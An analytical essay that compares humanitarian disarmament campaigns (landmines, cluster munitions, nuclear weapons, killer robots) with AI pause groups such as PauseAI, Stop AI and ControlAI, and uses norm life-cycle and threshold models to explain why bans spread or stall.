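# Landmine and Killer Robot Campaigns as Models for AI Pause Activism

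## The landmine, killer robot and AI pause campaigns in outline

Since 2023, a few activist groups have demanded that governments halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Their main fear is superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks and that its makers might not be able to control. Campaigns to outlaw a technology by treaty are older. The best known, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, won its treaty in 1997, five years after its launch. Stop Killer Robots, which veterans of the landmine campaign helped to build, has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention) since 2013 but has not yet won one.

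### Humanitarian disarmament and its campaigns

Both weapons campaigns practise humanitarian disarmament, an approach to weapons law that starts from the suffering a weapon causes, and in which civil society, survivors and willing states work together for new rules. According to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, humanitarian disarmament treaties prevent new harm and also oblige states to repair some past harm, for instance by clearing mined land and helping the injured. The typical goal is a ban, but the same movement also helped to produce a treaty that regulates the arms trade and a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities.

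Arms control between great powers starts with the governments that own the weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, they froze the number of their ballistic missile launchers. They bargained over how many each could have, and both kept what they had already built. Each wanted assurance about the other's arsenal, and victims took no part in the talks. A humanitarian disarmament treaty, by contrast, normally bans a whole class of weapon for every state that joins, and the states that write it need not be the ones with the largest stocks. The drawback is that the biggest military powers may stay outside, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty.

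Six NGOs launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, according to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017). An antipersonnel mine goes off when somebody steps on it, whether a soldier or a farmer, and can do so years after the war is over. The campaign lobbied for an international prohibition at a 1995 conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty. After states failed to agree there, it turned to talks outside the CCW, known as the Ottawa Process. In December 1997 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. The campaign received the Nobel Peace Prize the same year. It got the prohibition it wanted, at least from the states that joined. Of those, 94 have together destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Harvard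 Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, and 32 have finished clearing their land. Five European states left the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

Two later campaigns also won treaties banning weapons. The Cluster Munition Coalition, a sister of the landmine campaign, demanded a ban on bombs and shells that scatter small explosives over a wide area. Many of these explosives fail to go off at first and can later kill or injure people who disturb them, including children and returning refugees. Delegates in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) then sought a treaty outlawing nuclear weapons, which the great powers regard as the core of their defence. In 2017 it won both the treaty and the Nobel Peace Prize. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, which makes this the least complete of the three victories.

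Ten NGOs, several of them from the landmine campaign, formed what is now Stop Killer Robots in 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. They demanded a pre-emptive ban, one that states adopt before armies come to depend on the weapon. Horowitz and Macdonald could name only one earlier case, the ban on blinding lasers. States have discussed killer robots in CCW meetings since 2014 and in a formal group of government experts since 2017, but have not agreed on a treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision, and Russia has used this to stop progress towards binding law. Support elsewhere is wide. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask CCW members to complete their discussions "with a view to future negotiations", and those members are due to decide in Geneva in November 2026 what to do next.

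### The pause groups

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts signed the letter, including Elon Musk (Morgan, 2026), but no leading laboratory stopped.

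Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months later, in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. He took the name from the letter, and the Future of Life Institute is now the group's largest funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and has since become a volunteer network with national chapters. PauseAI's *Legal Information* records that its Dutch foundation was set up only in February 2024, which explains why two founding dates are in circulation.

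PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty that all UN members would sign, and for an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to approve large training runs before they start. The pause would cover any general system with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. FLOP are floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, and their total measures the size of a training run. By February 2025, PauseAI had removed GPT-4 from its wording. PauseAI (2025) called instead for "a temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems" and replaced the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It kept the other two limits.

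The 2025 version also called the involvement of the United States and China crucial. In this respect PauseAI wants something closer to great-power arms control than to the landmine treaty, which went ahead without either country. In September 2026 Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, suggested that activists ask for a pause treaty between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and for a British summit to negotiate one.

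PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI, though the shared name often causes confusion. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on animal welfare, founded it after the 2023 letter. Her post *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* explains that it has its own legal status. Its mission statement, on Idealist's *PauseAI US* page, demands a pause on frontier AI development "until it is safe to proceed", which the group pursues through petitions and grassroots lobbying. Elmore also wants an international treaty, so the two organizations' stated aims differ very little, but PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US. Passages quoted in readers' comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* give as one reason that attacking people's character goes against PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence.

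Stop AI grew out of an earlier disagreement over civil disobedience, which PauseAI does not allow. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who met through PauseAI, wanted to use it and set up their own group in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* and Morgan give similar accounts of the split. Stop AI wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is smarter and more economically productive than any one human across all domains. It also wants existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4 destroyed, and the companies devoted to building them dissolved. Later, it would phase out any neural network trained with more than 10^12 FLOP. An ordinary laptop can do that much arithmetic in seconds, so read literally, the limit would cover far more than chatbots.

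Stop AI deliberately and openly breaks the law but promises to remain nonviolent. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that San Francisco prosecutors charged Stop AI organizer Wynd Kaufmyn with trespassing, unlawful assembly and obstructing business after a February 2025 blockade of OpenAI's headquarters. In August 2026, a member of the group told Democracy Now! about serving a sentence for blocking OpenAI's doors.

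ControlAI, by contrast, organizes no demonstrations. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI company run by Connor Leahy, in 2023. Its staff lobby lawmakers for a ban on developing superintelligence, and they buy advertising, once hiring a blimp to fly over an AI safety summit. Transformer considers the group's most notable success to be a statement on AI's extinction risk that it persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign. Fournes puts ControlAI's operating budget at roughly ten times PauseAI's.

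Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, leads Stop the AI Race, one of the newest groups. He wants an international agreement that includes China to pause the training of larger and more capable models. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

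Pull the Plug, a British group, is only loosely a pause group. It formally demands citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI should develop, and such an assembly could in principle vote to continue development. It has nonetheless marched alongside PauseAI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* says that Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up at the end of 2025. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* puts the launch in January 2026. Both dates could be right if the founders spent a few weeks preparing.

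| Group | Founded | Demand | Main method | Attitude to lawbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Global pause on frontier AI until it is safe and under democratic control | Protests, volunteer chapters | PauseAI makes protesters pledge to obey the law |
| PauseAI US | After the March 2023 letter | Pause on frontier AI until it is safe to proceed | Grassroots lobbying, petitions, protests | Commits itself to following the law |
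| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanent ban on AGI, destruction of existing general-purpose models | Blockades and other civil disobedience | Breaks the law openly, rejects violence |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | Lobbying lawmakers, advertising | Keeps to conventional lobbying |
| Stop the AI Race | Active by July 2026 | Temporary international halt to training more powerful models | Marches to company offices | No position in the Hindustan Times report |
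| Pull the Plug | Late 2025 or January 2026 | Legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI | Disrupting industry events, marches | Advocates direct action |

### Pauses, bans and permanent bans

Most of these groups want some kind of AI development to stop. They part ways over what would allow it to start again.

PauseAI proposes a conditional pause, which would end once people know how to build the systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, so a laboratory could have complied by waiting and using the time for safety work. PauseAI's pause has no set length. It could last two years or fifty, and PauseAI accepts that it might never end, because alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its designers intend, may have no solution. In that case, PauseAI holds that nobody should ever train such systems.

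Unlike a pause, which interrupts development that is otherwise allowed, a ban until safety is shown makes prohibition the default, and whoever wants to build has to make the case first. The Future of Life Institute moved to this position in October 2025 with a second public statement, whose signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

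Both demands forbid something unless a condition holds. The bigger practical difference is in what they forbid. PauseAI would stop the next large training run, while the 2025 statement would prohibit a type of system that does not exist yet. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines this system as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A company could keep training stronger models under such a prohibition as long as regulators accepted that it was building something less capable than that.

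Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI. It argues that no experiment could ever show that an AGI will stay safe forever, so no future evidence could justify lifting the ban. It is so sure of this that it wants a new US federal agency for AI whose members must all believe that controlling an AGI is impossible. PauseAI treats the same claim as an open question.

Of the three positions, Stop AI's is the closest in form to the weapons treaties. The treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all have unlimited duration. States can withdraw from them, but the Mine Ban Treaty has no clause that would permit antipersonnel mines again if someone designed a safer one. None of these treaties offers a model for a prohibition that ends when its object becomes safe, which is what PauseAI and most of its allies are asking for.

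## What pause groups took from disarmament campaigns and what they took from elsewhere

Pause groups want a treaty that stops a dangerous technology, as the landmine campaign did, but they could have decided that an international problem needs an international agreement without ever hearing of that campaign. Better evidence of copying would be a document in which a pause group names its model, or people and organizations that work for both causes.

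Plenty of evidence shows that weapons campaigners borrowed from earlier campaigns. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, a veteran of the landmine campaign, told a Harvard audience that the campaign against cluster munitions "used the same approach" (Harvard Gazette, 2018). That approach was a coalition of progressive governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross and UN agencies. According to *What Can We Learn from Past Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns?*, a brief from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, the efforts behind the 2017 nuclear weapons treaty also drew on the landmine campaign's success. The editor who introduced the article by Horowitz and Macdonald wrote that activists were applying the landmine model to autonomous weapons.

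Pause groups openly borrow the goal of a treaty, mostly from nuclear arms control. Their organizing tactics come from elsewhere, and their strongest link to the landmine and killer robot campaigns is through a few people and one organization.

### The treaties they name

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that governments can ban superhuman AI by treaty, as they did with blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damaged the ozone layer. The laser ban is part of the history of humanitarian disarmament, and states adopted it at the same 1995 conference that failed to ban landmines. But both bans required governments and companies to give up fairly little, since no army relied on blinding lasers and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. PauseAI itself stresses how much money and power companies and countries stand to gain from AI, so its two examples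 show that treaty bans are possible, but not that governments will accept one that requires them to give up a lot.

PauseAI adds that a small group of countries often starts such a treaty, frequently at a summit, and that others join later. This describes the Ottawa Process, though PauseAI does not mention it. PauseAI also proposes a second route, in which activists and governments persuade one of the companies that dominate the AI chip supply chain (Nvidia, TSMC or ASML) to pause, but it names no precedent for this.

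In PauseAI's 2026 strategy essay, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes contrast an AI pause with past moratoria such as the one on human cloning. They argue that those moratoria came about without a strong political constituency, but that a pause on AI needs one because companies and governments have far stronger reasons to continue. Cloning is also a weak precedent for a treaty, since the UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration on it is not binding and the prohibition rests mainly on national laws.

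The landmine campaign would have better suited the pause groups' argument about public pressure. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign and shared its Nobel Prize, made much the same point. In *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999), she recalled that few people at the launch had imagined a grassroots movement could get governments to negotiate a ban within five years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit, is much older than the pause groups but also wants a global halt. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Scher (2025) listed several useful analogies: the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which banned CFCs. MIRI also borrowed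 verification arrangements for its draft treaty. Scher explained that the treaty's inspectorate follows the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that its challenge inspections, which let one state ask for a check on a suspicious site in another, resemble those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Scher used the analogies for a modest purpose, to answer people who think that regulating AI is unheard of, and he was frank about where they break down:

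- Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI.
- A more powerful AI system is both more useful and more dangerous, whereas a nuclear weapon has an obviously dangerous purpose.
- The market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, whereas Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion when he spoke. (These are different measures, but the gap is enormous.)
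- Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too.

The last difference would make a treaty easier because a government would have a selfish reason to hold back. But the government would first have to believe in the danger, and Scher conceded that people do not yet see AI as dangerous the way they see nuclear or chemical weapons.

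The NPT is also an imperfect model for a pause. As Scher described the bargain, the nuclear states keep their weapons, and other countries forgo them in return for access to nuclear power. A pause would require the most from the leading countries, because their companies are closest to superintelligence. MIRI can use the NPT's inspection system but not its bargain, which would let those countries continue.

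ControlAI's founder similarly appeals to nuclear history. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) called for a "trust but verify" regime. He answered doubts that Washington and Beijing could cooperate by noting that people had also doubted nuclear nonproliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This history is weak evidence for a treaty. Deterrence may explain the absence of nuclear attacks just as well, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Miotti's comparison of how nuclear weapons and advanced AI are made is more convincing. Both depend on a large industrial process that outsiders can trace, and in AI's case a handful of companies make the essential equipment. He expects this advantage to fade within years as algorithms improve and hardware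 shrinks.

None of these groups cites the landmine campaign. It does not appear in PauseAI's theory of change, da Rui and Fournes's essay, Miotti's essay, or Scher's analogies.

A landmine treaty without the United States still clears minefields in the countries that join. But if, as Scher assumes, superintelligence built anywhere threatens people everywhere, a treaty without the United States or China would fail to prevent the danger it was meant to address. Someone who holds this view has good reason to look instead to agreements that bound the most powerful states and let inspectors check on them.

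### Organizing methods from domestic movements

Da Rui and Fournes want to give politicians a reason to act on what they already believe. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes conclude that politicians need to see organized voters who care about catastrophic AI risk, in addition to getting good briefings.

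They turn to research on social movements to learn how to organize those voters. All eight works in their bibliography concern movements, organizing or the spread of behaviour, and none is a study of disarmament. They include Bill Moyer's theory of the roles activists play, Charles Tilly's account of what impresses politicians, and Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 project in which volunteers went to Mississippi to register Black voters. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but McAdam found that those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their social ties to other participants and their previous experience of organizing, and less in the strength of their conviction.

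PauseAI concludes from this that it should recruit through friends and colleagues. Da Rui and Fournes add Damon Centola's finding that people usually need to hear from several contacts they trust before they take a risky public stand, which an advertising campaign cannot arrange. They also want each organizer to train the next ones, a practice they credit to Ella Baker of the American civil rights movement. They take from Mark and Paul Engler the idea that a sudden event can bring crowds into a movement and briefly make possible what had seemed impossible, provided that the organization has already been built.

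This research is useful for filling a march or starting a local chapter, but much less useful for deciding who should draft a treaty, which governments should lead, or what to do when a government blocks the talks. Weapons campaigners have decades of experience with these problems. The gap is partly deliberate, since da Rui and Fournes leave policy drafting to organizations such as ControlAI and MIRI.

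Pause groups recognize that a pause needs a government with enough influence to convene the talks. Canada did this for landmines in Ottawa, but pause groups took the idea from AI diplomacy. Their example is Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

### People and organizations in both causes

The Future of Life Institute has worked for years on both autonomous weapons and general AI. In 2018 it organized a pledge in which more than 2,400 individuals promised not to help make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons and called on governments to pass laws against them (Fortune, 2018). It published the pledge at a large AI research conference in Stockholm, where many people able to build such weapons would see it.

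The institute used a similar tactic on general AI. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatories for its 2023 pause letter. The superintelligence statement followed in October 2025, and Nolan (2025) covered it on the day of its launch in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. In this case, the tactic seems to have moved from one cause to the other along with the organization that used it. One important difference is that signing the 2025 statement committed people to less. It asked for a prohibition that governments would have to impose, mostly on others, whereas the 2018 signatories made a promise about their own conduct, which an engineer could keep by refusing a job.

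The institute still works on weapons issues. In November 2026, CCW members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons for two more years without committing to binding rules. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that states were content to talk about the subject for a 14th year, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The institute also funds PauseAI, which further links the two causes.

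CNA also quoted Beatrice Fihn, who accused the same meeting of "pushing the can down the road". Fihn led ICAN when it won its treaty, and in 2018 she shared the platform with Goose at Harvard. She now runs Lex International, an advocacy group for international law. The Future of Life Institute lists her among the signatories of the superintelligence statement and calls her a Nobel laureate, although the Nobel Committee gave the prize to ICAN. She is the clearest example of a disarmament leader who has endorsed a prohibition on a form of general AI, but her signature is not evidence that she has advised any pause group on how to win one.

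Jody Williams's position is less clear. In July 2026 she spoke on a panel about the moral challenges of AI and war at a Nobel laureates' assembly on the Vatican's estate outside Rome. According to the Australian National University's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly*, the laureates in attendance signed the resulting Rome Declaration. That would include Williams, but the university does not name her as a signatory.

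The declaration, which The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) reproduces in full, calls for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", which goes well beyond weapons but is milder than a pause. The signatories want governments and companies to make a slowdown possible through shared verification and evaluations. They demand a new AI treaty only on the reckless use of AI in nuclear command and launch systems. The assembly's more than 200 participants included experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026).

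One of the assembly's organizing partners was Pugwash, a network of scientists that has worked against nuclear weapons since 1957 (Pugwash, *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*). Organizations with a long record in disarmament have therefore begun to work on frontier AI, but they treat it alongside nuclear weapons and have not adopted PauseAI's demand.

PauseAI and the traditional peace group Peace Movement Aotearoa, of New Zealand, both signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organized by Niki Iliadis, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Mark Nitzberg. So did Tegmark and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organization that enforces the chemical weapons ban. The organizers want an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, and suggest autonomous weapons without meaningful human control as one possible red line. The call does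 not commit signatories to any particular line, which helps explain why more than 90 organizations, including AI developers, signed it. Signing the same call is only a slight connection, much weaker than the one through the Future of Life Institute.

### The anti-nuclear movement as a rival model

AI activists should arguably copy the mass movement against nuclear weapons instead of the campaign against landmines. Most armies could manage without antipersonnel mines, but nuclear weapons were central to the rivalry between the superpowers, as frontier AI may be to the rivalry between the United States and China. Protesters still seem to have influenced what governments did with nuclear weapons.

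The historian Lawrence Wittner calls public campaigns against nuclear weapons surprisingly effective. His *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009) describes three waves of protest. Atomic scientists, pacifists, advocates of world government and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped start the first in the late 1940s. Peace Policy, a University of Notre Dame publication, makes the stronger claim that progress in limiting nuclear arms has usually resulted from protest and organized advocacy. Its examples include the movement against atmospheric nuclear tests in the late 1950s and early 1960s and the freeze campaigns of the 1980s. Both sources are about nuclear weapons, so applying their conclusions to AI is an inference.

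The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign is the closest match to PauseAI. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, provided that both stopped and each could check that the other had. It did not require them to give up their existing arsenals first. PauseAI likewise demands a mutual halt to further development, and Fournes's idea of a treaty between Trump and Xi would fit this model.

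The Freeze campaign never won a freeze on nuclear weapons. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a class of missiles, but historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve, since Gorbachev had his own reasons for wanting to cut military spending. The earlier movement against nuclear tests had a more direct success in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, though they continued testing underground. The test-ban movement had an advantage that AI campaigners lack, because scientists could measure radioactive fallout in milk and in children's teeth.

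"Copy the anti-nuclear movement" is also ambiguous advice, because the movement includes both ICAN and the Freeze. ICAN sought a treaty without the nuclear powers, while the Freeze put pressure on one of them directly. The Freeze is the more relevant example for a group that needs both Washington and Beijing to stop, but it depended on Americans being free to march and vote. Soviet citizens could not campaign in the same way, and independent protest in China is very difficult today. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that PauseAI has not yet built an organized presence anywhere in Asia.

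## How norm theory explains a successful ban

Like the pause groups, ICAN and the Freeze campaign could not make treaties themselves, so they had to turn a demand by private citizens into a rule that governments would accept. Political scientists' best-known account of how this happens is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which appeared less than a year after the Mine Ban Treaty and included landmines among its examples. Finnemore and Sikkink defined a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. They argued that successful norms go through three stages, with a tipping point between the first and the second.

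### The life cycle of a norm

In the first stage, emergence, people or groups called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others to accept a new standard of proper behaviour, and look for governments that will adopt it early. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, became a norm entrepreneur after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found the organization that became the International Committee of the Red Cross and promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protects medical staff and the wounded. Commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant was asking them to give up something useful.

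Campaigners' chances improve when governments write the new standard into a treaty or the rules of an international organization. Everyone can then tell what counts as a violation, and states can agree on how to respond to one. Finnemore and Sikkink consider this step usual but not necessary, because women's suffrage spread without it.

The second stage is the norm cascade, in which states adopt a norm quickly, largely because others have done so. Early adopters and campaigners praise governments that join and criticize those that hold back, and the pressure sometimes includes sanctions. A government may join because it wants to look legitimate to its own citizens or belong among its peers, or because its leaders want to think well of themselves.

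Women's suffrage provides the best evidence that norms spread differently after the tipping point. Between 1848, the year of the Seneca Falls convention, and 1930, twenty countries gave women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some where the government faced little domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a norm needs strong domestic movements until it reaches the tipping point, after which pressure from abroad can be enough.

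In the last stage, internalization, people stop arguing about the norm. Few governments today, for example, debate whether slavery is useful. The landmine ban has not reached this stage everywhere, since five European states have recently left the treaty. Many norms never reach the tipping point.

### The tipping point and the landmine figures

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively proposed two conditions for tipping. One is that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. By 1930, twenty states had given women the vote, roughly a third of those that existed.

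The other condition is that the early adopters include critical states, without which the norm would fail to achieve much of its purpose. A country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to a ban on them. France and Britain both produced mines, so their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 mattered more. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela, whose support influenced other governments, especially in Africa. A norm can still spread without every critical state, as the landmine ban did after the United States refused to join.

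For landmines, Finnemore and Sikkink counted 60 states in favour of a ban by May 1997. That was 32% of the UN's 185 members at the time, which fits their rule. They wrote that 124 states ratified the treaty that December, but in fact 122 states signed it in Ottawa that month, and most ratified later. The treaty came into force only in March 1999, after 40 ratifications. The correction hardly affects their argument, because support still doubled in about seven months.

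It is less certain that the doubling was a cascade. Canada had invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign, and a deadline can produce a rush of signatures from states that decided much earlier. Governments also gave up fairly little by joining. Horowitz and Macdonald argue that the ban met weak opposition partly because newer technologies did the same military jobs better by the 1990s. Some governments may have joined because others had, and some because they no longer needed landmines, but the totals don't show how many joined for each reason.

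The one-third figure is also less precise than it looks. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that where a treaty exists, the number of ratifications it needs to enter into force may approximate the critical mass. For the Mine Ban Treaty that number was 40, or 22% of UN members. They also admit that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will. The theory is therefore too imprecise to justify a campaign treating a third of the world's governments as its target.

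### Advocacy networks and the issues that suit them

A norm has to reach dozens of governments before any cascade can begin. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied the transnational advocacy networks that carry norms from country to country. These networks link NGOs, local activists, journalists and sympathetic officials who share a cause and exchange information about it. E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War* applies Keck and Sikkink's four kinds of tactic to the landmine campaign:

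- Information politics means supplying credible facts that officials and reporters can use. Human Rights Watch and other NGOs published weekly casualty figures and estimates of how long clearance would take.
- Symbolic politics means using events and people that make the issue vivid, such as Princess Diana's visits to partially cleared minefields in Angola and Bosnia.
- Leverage politics means getting someone more powerful to apply the pressure. Campaigners lobbied government delegations at UN meetings in the hope that those governments would press others.
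- Accountability politics means holding a government to its own words. Bill Clinton called for the "eventual elimination" of landmines in 1994, which gave campaigners a promise to quote when Washington hesitated.

Networks are especially useful to activists whose own government ignores or silences them, because they can ask allies abroad to press that government from outside. Keck and Sikkink call this a "boomerang." Pause groups would need something like it for China, but it starts with local activists asking for help, and PauseAI has no organization there that could do so.

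Keck and Sikkink also argue that issues cross borders more easily when they involve legal equality of opportunity or bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially when the chain of cause and effect behind the harm is short. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the temperance movement, which many of the same people organized, never reached its tipping point, since drinkers seemed mainly to harm themselves. Norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger once people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke, which harm people who never chose the risk.

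Landmines fit this pattern almost perfectly. When somebody lays a mine and a child steps on it and loses a leg, people can see the connection without an expert explaining it.

Richard Price, another political scientist, doubts that the kind of harm a weapon does determines whether states ban it. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many legal weapons, yet states singled them out for a ban. He attributes this partly to an older rule against poison, which opponents of chemical weapons could extend to gas. In his work on landmines, he calls this technique grafting. Campaigners attach a new norm to one that governments already accept, so that governments look inconsistent if they refuse the new one.

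Landmine campaigners grafted their ban onto the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. Nobody aims a buried mine when it explodes, so its user cannot make that distinction. We cannot tell from the landmine case whether Price or Keck and Sikkink have the better explanation, because the campaign had both a visible harm and an old rule to build on. The case of chemical weapons favours Price's explanation, while the temperance campaign favours Keck and Sikkink's.

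Stop Killer Robots appeals to the same two rules, arguing that machines lack the judgment to tell a soldier from a civilian or to weigh whether an attack is proportionate. These rules support a ban on autonomous weapons less firmly than they supported a ban on landmines. As Horowitz and Macdonald point out, a highly accurate machine that feels no fatigue or desire for revenge might in some cases kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. If so, supporters of autonomous weapons could appeal to the same rules.

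### Why some cascades stall

Two groups with almost the same opinions can behave very differently. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why with simple arithmetic about rioters, and the same arithmetic applies to governments and voters.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) supposed that each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot to make joining worthwhile for that person. Joining becomes safer as the crowd grows because the police can arrest only so many people. Thresholds vary because some people care more than others or have less to lose.

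In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

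If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference no survey would detect. The first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins in and the riot ends.

In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by round t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. The share in the next round is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for everyone to join: at every level L from 0 to one less than the group's size, more than L people have thresholds of L or lower. The first crowd has L + 1 such people at every level. The second fails at L = 1, where only one person qualifies and the cascade needs two.

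Granovetter warned that a newspaper would report the first event as a riot by radicals and the second as one troublemaker in front of a group of solid citizens, although the crowds differ by a single person. So people may fail to act even when most of them want to.

PauseAI is counting on something similar. Its strategists believe that many people, including politicians, already worry about catastrophic AI risk but will not act until they see others doing so. Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position and then asked for more public support, which is consistent with this belief. If much of the public is waiting in the same way, their silence is weak evidence that they don't care, and a small visible movement could bring out a much larger one. The economist Timur Kuran has made the related argument that the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse surprised almost everyone because people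 had hidden what they really wanted.

The same arithmetic can explain why a movement stays small for decades. In the stalled crowd, one more person willing to riot alone would restart the cascade, since two rioters are enough for the two people with threshold 2, and everyone else would follow. But if the next most willing people were waiting for 50 others, one more volunteer would draw in no one else. A pause group cannot see where such gaps lie. It cannot find them from polls on worry, because a worried person may prefer ordinary regulation to a pause and never join, however many others do. Granovetter's model takes people's preferences as given and leaves out how anyone might change them, which is most of a campaigner's work.

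Real people are also less rigid than those in the example. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of acting, p = 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))), where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already active and m sets how strictly people stick to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, one of the values they used, each of the two people with threshold 2 in the stalled crowd has a 45% chance of joining in any round, so the stall is unlikely to last. Macy and Evtushenko found that chance has a much stronger effect in larger groups, so it is more likely to help a movement of millions of citizens than a campaign among 193 governments.

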